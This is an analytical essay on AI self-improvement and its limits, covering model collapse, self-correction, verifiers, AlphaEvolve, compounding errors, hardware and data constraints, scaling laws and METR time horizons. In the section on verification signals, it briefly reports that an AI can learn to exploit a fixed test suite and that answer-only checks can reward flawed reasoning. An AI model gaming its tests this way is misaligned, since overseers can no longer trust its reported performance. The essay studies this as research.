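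A stricter AI would accept only changes that it could prove to be good. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system, which he named the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of its own code under this rule. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out a difficulty for AIs of this kind, which they called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an AI acts only when a formal system S proves that the action is safe, and it is designing a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the AI has to prove in S that whenever S proves an action safe, the action is safe. But according to a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, if S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", S also proves P. Let P be "this action is safe". If S could prove its own reliability for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The AI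 could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system, which S may be able to prove reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on.

The obstacle blocks only this general kind of trust. An AI can still prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps, because that proof is about the routine and not about S. It can also rely on evidence instead of proof, as mathematicians do when they trust arithmetic without a proof that it is consistent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, does this by keeping changes to its own code if they do well on coding benchmarks. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a more serious problem for guaranteeing that every future version will be safe than for making the next version more capable.

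In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to general intelligence. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of encountering each one, a measure of performance, and a budget of compute, memory and time. He argues that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether that agent meets the definition, and that therefore no agent can certify itself or its successor.

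The proof seems to have a gap. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop, whereas Majumdar's agents can take only a fixed number of steps. Such an agent can read only a limited amount of input, so a big enough computer could in principle run it on every input it is able to read. The number of cases would be astronomical, and an agent with the same step limit could hardly work through them. That makes certification impractical, but it doesn't show that no program could do it.

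Majumdar makes a sounder point about testing. However many tests an agent passes, it might still fail on tasks that the tests did not include. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests drawn at random. Testers can therefore put an upper bound on the likely failure rate for a known mix of tasks, but not for every mix the agent might face. Majumdar grants that an agent may still improve on the tasks it can observe, and ordinary engineering has never been able to guarantee more than that.

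### Training on a model's own output

The most famous experiment on the subject is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It showed that when each model learns from the output of the one before, rare cases disappear first, and the output may eventually bear little resemblance to the original data. The paper calls this model collapse. For example, a word that makes up one in a thousand words of a text has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand words. If it is absent and the next model learns only from that sample, neither that model nor its successors will ever use the word.

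They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation of every passage in the collection, the next model was trained on those continuations, and the process was repeated. When the later models saw none of the original text, the researchers reported a performance loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

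The experiment had no evaluator, so each model learned from everything its predecessor wrote, good or bad. The results therefore apply to repeated copying rather than to attempts to improve.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned another feature of such experiments, that each generation's data replaced the data before it. On the internet, new text accumulates alongside the old. The researchers trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Errors on test stories grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but for every model they tried, errors stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Equally large collections of purely machine-written stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data did not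 fully explain the difference.

They also explained the difference mathematically for a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations there is 100 times as much as after one. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much, because its data are a shrinking share of the total. The sum

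1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

The result held only partly for images. Models that generated faces still got worse when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in the language experiment, so a fixed set of good data protected the later models even though humans had not written it. Avoiding collapse does not by itself improve a model, because its own unselected output contains nothing from which it could learn a skill it lacks.

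A model can improve by training on its own attempts if a check selects the good ones. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model attempts problems many times and is trained on the reasoning that reaches the known answer. A model that solves a problem one time in five has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, so training can turn occasional successes into regular ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu, describes this method as the backbone of a large field. Because the method checks only the answer, it can also train a model on wrong reasoning that happened to reach the right one. Even a sound check may not be enough. The survey cites a 2026 study by Jianzhe Lin in which models trained on code that had to pass tests got better and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to almost no correct answers.

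Chen and colleagues conclude that a self-improvement loop with no outside information degrades, but that no practical system has to work that way. Nobody has established how much outside information is needed to prevent the degradation.

### Asking a model to check itself

A model might also improve by rereading its answers and correcting them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. In one version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

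| Model and test | First answer | Stopped when right | Unaided, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier researchers had reported gains like those in the third column as evidence of self-correction. But the models were stopped once they had the right answer, which would raise even a guesser's score. Someone choosing at random among five options has a 20% chance of being right on the first attempt and a 49% chance of being right at least once in three independent attempts. When the models were not told whether they were right, their scores fell, and on the mathematics questions GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer.

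Some of the drops are too small to mean much. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each test, so its drop from 82% to 80% in common sense is a difference of four questions. The 13-question drop in mathematics is harder to dismiss.

Huang and colleagues also found a way for a model to do better without outside feedback. They had a version of GPT-3.5 answer each mathematics question nine times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 76.7% to 88.2%. Three copies of the model that debated their answers reached only 83.0% with the same number of responses. Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then be the most common. If the model makes the same mistake every time, voting does not help, and training on the winning answers can reinforce the mistake.

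These were models from 2023, and the "yet" in the paper's title was appropriate. Developers have since trained models both to solve problems and to refine their solutions, using a single reward for correct answers. Chen and colleagues report that most new systems base their criticism on something outside the model, such as the result of running its code. They also describe a 2026 method by Tony Lee and Percy Liang that gives a model questions without answers, has it select from its own solutions, and trains it on those it selects. The model improved at mathematics, science and coding. This contradicts the strongest version of the objection, that a model can never improve by its own judgement, though it does not show how far such gains can go.

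### Which signals work

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that an AI can use to improve itself, from the most reliable to the least.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Applies to few tasks |
| Results of running something | A test suite or benchmark | A faulty program can pass, and an AI can learn to exploit a fixed test |
| Learned judge | A second language model that grades answers | Limited by the judge's own ability |
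| Self-assessment | The model's confidence in its answer | Easiest to fool |

They found that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tend to use the signals at the top. They are right to call this a pattern in the literature and "not a measured law", because it also has a simpler explanation. Researchers can demonstrate an improvement only if they can measure it, and they can measure it best where good verifiers exist. If an AI became a better judge of poetry, for example, the improvement might not show up in these papers. The survey also relies heavily on recent and untested work, since 74% of its papers appeared in 2026.

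The ranking helps explain why research itself is difficult to automate. An AI can run an experiment and read the score, but no test suite determines whether the experiment was worth doing. In one study described in the survey, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and were consistently too optimistic about their soundness. Thinking of a good question may be harder still, because an evaluator can only score the questions it is given.

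Chen and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' case: AI that learns only from itself tends to degrade, compute may limit growth, and current systems are poor at choosing problems. But they point out that none of these results limits what AI can achieve when it improves against outside tests while people choose the direction. AI companies already work roughly this way. If people remain necessary, they may limit the speed of progress, but the theorems and experiments do not show at what level of ability progress would stop.

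### From a proposal to an accepted change

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows how an outside verifier fits into such a process. It combines language models with evolutionary search, in which programs compete and the best ones serve as the starting point for new ones:

1. Engineers supply a working program and an evaluator that can score any replacement for it.
2. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one.
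3. The language model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version, discards it if it fails and otherwise gives it a score.
5. High-scoring programs join the collection, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. Engineers review the best program and decide whether to use it.

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, illustrates this. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 grids takes eight multiplications. Suppose a model proposes a method that takes six. The evaluator works through the algebra, finds that one entry in the result is wrong, and rejects the method. The model then proposes a method that takes seven, and the evaluator accepts it because every entry is right. The mathematician Volker Strassen found such a method in 1969. Larger grids can be split into quarters repeatedly, with the same proportional saving at each split, so after ten splits the new method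 needs about 26% as many multiplications as the ordinary one.

Mathematicians had used the eight-step method for generations before Strassen improved on it, yet a computer can check his method in an instant. So an evaluator doesn't have to be as clever as whoever finds the improvement. This answers one form of the objection, which is that a system could never recognise work better than its makers could produce. It doesn't answer the objection for tasks such as choosing a research topic, where judging a proposal may be as hard as making it.

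According to Chen and colleagues, AlphaEvolve discovered faster matrix-multiplication code, better scheduling for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. They call AlphaEvolve the clearest example so far of AI output feeding back into AI development. But people chose those problems and wrote the evaluators. The survey also cites evidence that a better search procedure can substitute for a larger language model, so the software around the model is partly responsible for the results.

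### Models that do not change after training

Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better machine, which can be a different one. The common objection that a deployed language model cannot improve itself because its parameters are frozen therefore does not rule out progress from one model to the next. A frozen model can write training code, produce and select data, and run experiments for its successor, which then does the same for the model after it. The evaluator problem remains, because developers compare each new model with the old one before they release it.

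A 2026 system called A-Evolve-Training carried out part of this process. Chen and colleagues report that it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of about 4,000. During training, its internal test scores reached record highs while its outside results stayed the same. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. This is a striking example of an AI correcting its own evaluator, but it is a single case reported by its developers. People also set the system's goal, and it could detect the problem only because it had an outside result to compare with.

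Improvements can also accumulate in the harness, for example as written instructions that a model looks up when it needs them. Models have been weaker at making this kind of improvement. On the SkillsBench benchmark, instructions written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

When a model's parameters are frozen, what it discovers in use reaches the next model's parameters only through another training run, which causes a delay. Some researchers now update a model's parameters while it is in use, which shortens the delay but leaves less time to check whether each update has improved the model.

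## Whether language models or their resources run out first

Many sceptics accept that a machine could surpass people but doubt that a language model will. Some think the models make mistakes that no amount of training can remove. Others expect companies to run out of text, electricity, chips or money before the models get good enough.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expressed the first objection as a formula in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some probability e of taking the answer off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is right is therefore (1 − e)ⁿ, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets out. If e is 1%, a model writes 100 tokens without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that only a different design would solve the problem.

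*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the formula's two assumptions, that the error rate stays the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake. The second assumption greatly affects the result. If a system with a 1% error rate catches and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

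The formula can also support optimism. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes a task with probability s if the task has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps at an accuracy of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long, although a test made up of short questions would hardly register it.

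Real errors depend on one another, and in some models this makes the problem worse than LeCun assumed. After a mistake, a model predicts each further token from text that already contains the mistake, a problem that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues measured its effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth word even the best model in one group had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more they inserted, the more new mistakes the model made, and larger models were no less prone to this.

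Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models. In a version of the task that required many steps in a single reply, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and the next best model completed 432.

An experiment with multiplication suggests that models contain some information about whether they have made a mistake. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so the other digits of the answer should not affect it. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit more accurately and confidently when the digits before it were correct.

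### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that models break down on longer problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

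The researchers compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning. On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, on harder ones the reasoning versions did better, and beyond a certain size both failed every time. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. Two other results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models always failed, the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the instructions did not help.

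A sudden collapse need not mean that the model has met a kind of problem it cannot reason about. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a small and constant error rate would produce something similar:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 0.3% error per move | Success at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 91% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 68% | 96% |
| 8 | 255 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5% | 74% |
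| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 29% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) develops this explanation by attributing the mistakes to imprecision in how a model picks out the relevant tokens among many similar ones. It finds that a formula based on this idea matches the observed error rates in several tasks, including some where the model was given the method. But a constant error rate does not explain all the results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around the 40th move, much earlier than the table suggests, and one model made more than 100 moves before a mistake with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

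Lawsen (2025) criticized the experiment itself in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple's researchers had counted the models' failures on these puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long solutions ran into the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, twelve disks need some 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000. In what the reply calls preliminary tests, Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, and the models usually wrote a correct one.

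The first criticism was right, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs in a revised version. They noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Output limits explain much less. Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they were stopping before they had to. But the models also made illegal moves long before they could have run out of space. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the training data probably contain the program, so writing it out proves little about reasoning. That is fair, but a superintelligent system would be allowed to write programs.

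Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that output length was not a limit, and it still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, however, the model reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution was therefore a poor predictor of how well the model did.

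The clearest demonstration that compounding can be overcome used the same puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system asks a language model for one move at a time and shows it only what it needs for that move. It discards replies that are badly formatted, since these are more likely to be wrong in other ways, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

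pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so the system has a 34% chance of getting all of the million or so steps right. With k = 4, the chance is 99%. A fairly small model without step-by-step reasoning was good enough.

People had divided the task into steps beforehand, and Meyerson and colleagues say that how to find good steps automatically is an open question. Research projects seldom come already divided into steps, and voting still fails if the most popular answer is wrong. LeCun's formula therefore gives good reason to expect trouble on long tasks where nobody can check the intermediate steps, but it does not set a limit on what systems built from language models can do.

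### Proofs that some errors will remain

Two theorems are often cited as proof that language models will always state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the answer given by a function that stands for the truth. Their proof resembles Turing's:

1. List all the models in order, and all possible questions in order.
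2. Let the true answer to the first question be one that the first model does not give.
3. Let the true answer to the second question be one that neither of the first two models gives, and continue in this way.
4. The tenth model is then wrong about every question from the tenth onwards, and each of the others fails in the same way.

The theorem shows that no model can be right about every function that a computer could calculate. But the "truth" in step 2 is made up specifically so that the models on the list get it wrong, and nothing connects it to medicine or history. The proof also works for a list of any other computer programs. If a computer could reproduce a person's answers, that person could be on the list too.

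In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on how often certain models give false answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The bound applies to a model that has had only its initial training and whose confidence matches its accuracy. Its error rate is at least roughly equal to the share of these facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model will get about a fifth or more wrong. The reasoning draws on a method that goes back to Turing and I. J. Good, which uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how many have not been seen at all.

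Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can say that it doesn't know. They blame tests that give no credit for doing so. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so training for high scores encourages guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.4 points on average.

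Neither theorem rules out superhuman performance, which requires being better than people rather than perfect. Doctors misdiagnose patients and mathematicians publish faulty proofs. A minimum error rate would matter if it were higher than the human rate, or if a task allowed no errors and nothing outside the model could catch them. Neither paper shows that either condition holds in any important field.

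### What LeCun and Marcus would build instead

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed an alternative built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. The system would try out sequences of actions in this model and choose the one with the best predicted result. It would learn largely from video, predicting only the important features of a scene, such as where a car is going, and ignoring details such as how the leaves on a tree will move. LeCun left Meta to found a company that pursues this approach.

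LeCun's design addresses a weakness of language models, since a model that only continues text need not predict the consequences of an action. But a world model's errors also compound over a long plan unless the system keeps checking its predictions against what happens. Agents built on language models already do some of this checking when they run a command and read the result. Published results from LeCun's approach have mostly concerned video and robots, so they provide little evidence on whether it would do better at mathematics or research.

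Gary Marcus agrees that language models are not enough, but proposes a different remedy. In an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society, which R&D World reported, he argued that the benefits of scaling are only an observed trend, "like Moore's Law. And Moore's Law ran out." He pointed to Meta's Llama 4, which he said had fallen below the trend, and to GPT-5, which he called "just okay". He also said models fail when a problem differs from their training data, a weakness he first described in 1998. His example was an image with five hands when the user had asked for three. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus blames disappointing results on technology that has been unreliable from the start.

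Marcus believes the mind has separate parts that work in different ways, and he wants AI built the same way, including hybrids of neural networks and other methods. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of biological molecules. He suggested that AGI may not be the right goal for now. In his July 2026 essay, he wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so he doubts that later generations will call any single moment the singularity.

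GPT-5 is weaker evidence for Marcus's view than it seems. He found the model merely okay, but it completed almost five times as many steps as its nearest rival in Sinha's test, so a model can look like a small advance on short questions and a large one on long tasks. His case for hybrids is stronger, but it may not count against current AI companies, because AlphaEvolve, which adds evolutionary search and a separate evaluator to language models, is a hybrid by most definitions. If systems of this kind surpassed people, both Marcus, who argued for hybrids, and the companies, which kept using language models, could claim to have been right.

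### Text, electricity, memory and money

Even a method that works in principle can need more resources than developers have. The nearest limit is the supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Earlier research had found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, but with the amount of training data growing two- or threefold a year, reuse would delay the shortage by only a year or two.

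Training on text written by models can help for longer where a verifier can remove the mistakes. In mathematics and programming, developers can produce as many checked solutions as they can pay for. This is much harder for skills such as negotiation, where no program can separate good examples from bad ones. LeCun has pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. This suggests that video is a vast untapped source, though nobody knows how much general ability it would add. A shortage of human text would therefore end one way of improving models and slow others.

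Electricity is likely to become a limit later. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI identified power as the tightest constraint on training, but estimated that by 2030 a company could run a training project with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres would use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Power stations and grid connections are in short supply where they are needed, but companies can build more of both, so the shortage would delay progress rather than end it.

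Memory chips are already scarce. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two of the three main manufacturers, SK Hynix and Micron, said in late 2025 that they had sold everything they would make in 2026. New factories take several years to build, so this shortage also causes delay.

A lack of money could stop scaling more suddenly. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a single model would cost a trillion dollars in about 2035. Growth would have to slow before then unless AI had begun to earn a large share of the world's income. It could slow much sooner if investors lost confidence in what Marcus, quoted in R&D World, called "literally a trillion dollar bet". A crash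 could delay the research for many years, but it would not make superintelligence impossible, and the chips and data centres would still exist.

### The physics of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making models run on cheaper hardware, thinks the limits of hardware are more final. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) argues roughly as follows:

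1. Computing requires moving data as well as calculating, and moving data gets much more costly with distance. Most of the area of a modern chip already holds memory.
2. Every equal improvement in AI takes a multiple of the resources that the last one took.
3. Better graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI, used to cover this growing cost. But their performance for the money peaked in about 2018.
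4. Since then, gains have come from changes that engineers can make only once, such as storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 16.
5. These changes are almost used up. Better arrangements of chips within data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.
6. A superintelligence would face the same costs, so it could fill gaps in ability but could not improve itself without limit.

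Dettmers is right that some of these gains can't be repeated. Reducing each number from 16 bits to 4 means halving its size twice, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. But his date for the peak is open to dispute, because Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar was still improving by about 30% a year.

Dan Fu, who leads low-level software work at the AI cloud company Together AI, answered him within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argued that leading training runs perform only about 20% of the calculations their chips theoretically could, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. The models people were using had also not yet been trained on the newest clusters, which had more than 100,000 chips of the latest generation. The two debated the question in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*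 (2026).

Fu's figure for training allows at most a fivefold gain, since no chip can exceed 100% utilization. That would postpone the limit but not remove it. A stronger objection to Dettmers's argument is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Over five years, that would be equivalent to having 243 times as many chips. Dettmers anticipates this objection and argues that the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is close to physically optimal. But a design that moves data efficiently can still learn much less from that data than it could. Reasoning models, for example, improved a great deal through new training methods while still using the transformer.

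Progress in 2026 fits part of his argument. METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic that did not depend on faster growth in training compute. That could happen even if hardware is running out of improvements, but it contradicts his suggestion that AI had perhaps reached a plateau.

His sixth step depends on what counts as an equal improvement. An extra nine-tenths of a percentage point in accuracy may cost ten times as much as the previous one and still make the longest task a model can complete ten times as long. He also includes physical work in his definition of AGI and considers data for training robots too expensive to collect. That expense is a reason to expect slow progress in robotics, but less of a reason to expect it in AI research, which needs few robots. He accepts that language models are useful, and in January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of people's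 code and text.

Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not eat enough to supply a child with a larger brain. If so, the limit comes from what a human body can digest, which does not constrain a data centre. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Present chips need far more energy than a brain for comparable work, but the brain is evidence that physics allows much more efficient hardware, perhaps of a kind nobody yet knows how to build. So Dettmers could be right about GPUs and transformers, and progress could stall for decades, without superintelligence being physically impossible.

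## What the scaling evidence measures

Fu expects that companies can keep buying compute, but what the resulting models can do also matters. Researchers can predict quite accurately how well a larger model will guess the next token, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks it will complete. The tests that measure task completion also become less reliable as models approach the limits of what the tests cover.

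### Error at predicting text

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase parameters, training data and compute. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version of this scaling law in 2022:

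L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann's team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The loss cannot fall below E, because text is partly unpredictable however good the model is.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81, which halves its distance from the floor. The next hundredfold increase in compute halves the distance again. Dettmers is right about loss when he says that each equal improvement requires a multiple of the resources used for the last. The floor is less certain than the shape of the curve, since researchers at Epoch AI who refitted the data in 2024 put it at about 1.82.

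The formula does not predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. If a skill matters for only one token in 10,000, cutting a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to 1 lowers its overall loss by only 0.0004. Many tasks also require every token of the answer to be right, so errors compound as in LeCun's formula. For a ten-token answer, an accuracy of 60% per token brings success in 0.6% of attempts, 80% in 11%, and 95% in 60%. Steady gains in accuracy per token can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps were of this kind. This explains a leap after it has happened, but predicting one requires knowing how accurate the model must be before the ability becomes useful.

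The loss also measures only how well a model predicts text that people wrote. No point on the curve corresponds to human or superhuman ability.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures ability more directly. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the version that METR introduced in January 2026:

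1. METR collects tasks, 228 in this version, mostly in software engineering. A program scores each one automatically.
2. Skilled people attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and used an expert's figure instead.
3. Each model attempts each task repeatedly, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
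4. METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and p the model's chance of success, the curve is ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t.
5. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = a/b.

The following estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
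| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from a new version of the test. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

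The horizon used to double more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's January version put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

### What a 50% horizon means

A horizon of a week does not mean that a model can work unattended for a week or be relied on for a week's work. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On METR's curve, those figures imply that the model's odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven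 seconds. This is well outside the range where the curve is reliable, but it illustrates how much harder it is to be dependable than to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon has nevertheless grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would take. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It would make the 80% horizon about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. Ord has since concluded that the chance of failing in each minute probably falls as a task goes on.

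*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data can't show this either. Suppose a model can always do half of the tasks of a certain length and never the other half. It succeeds 50% of the time, even though its chance of success doesn't change during any task. Nguyen and Fithian found evidence for something like this. If each attempt succeeded independently at the rate the curve predicts, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but it did so on 83%. A 50% horizon therefore often reflects a mix of tasks that a model can do and tasks that it cannot. Retrying helps less than the percentage suggests, and voting among several attempts, the method that solved the million-step Tower of Hanoi, would often produce the same failure.

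### Scores that run out of room

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It estimates that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate, whereas METR found that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled on Anthropic's version. The companies use different versions and compare different periods, so neither figure confirms the other.

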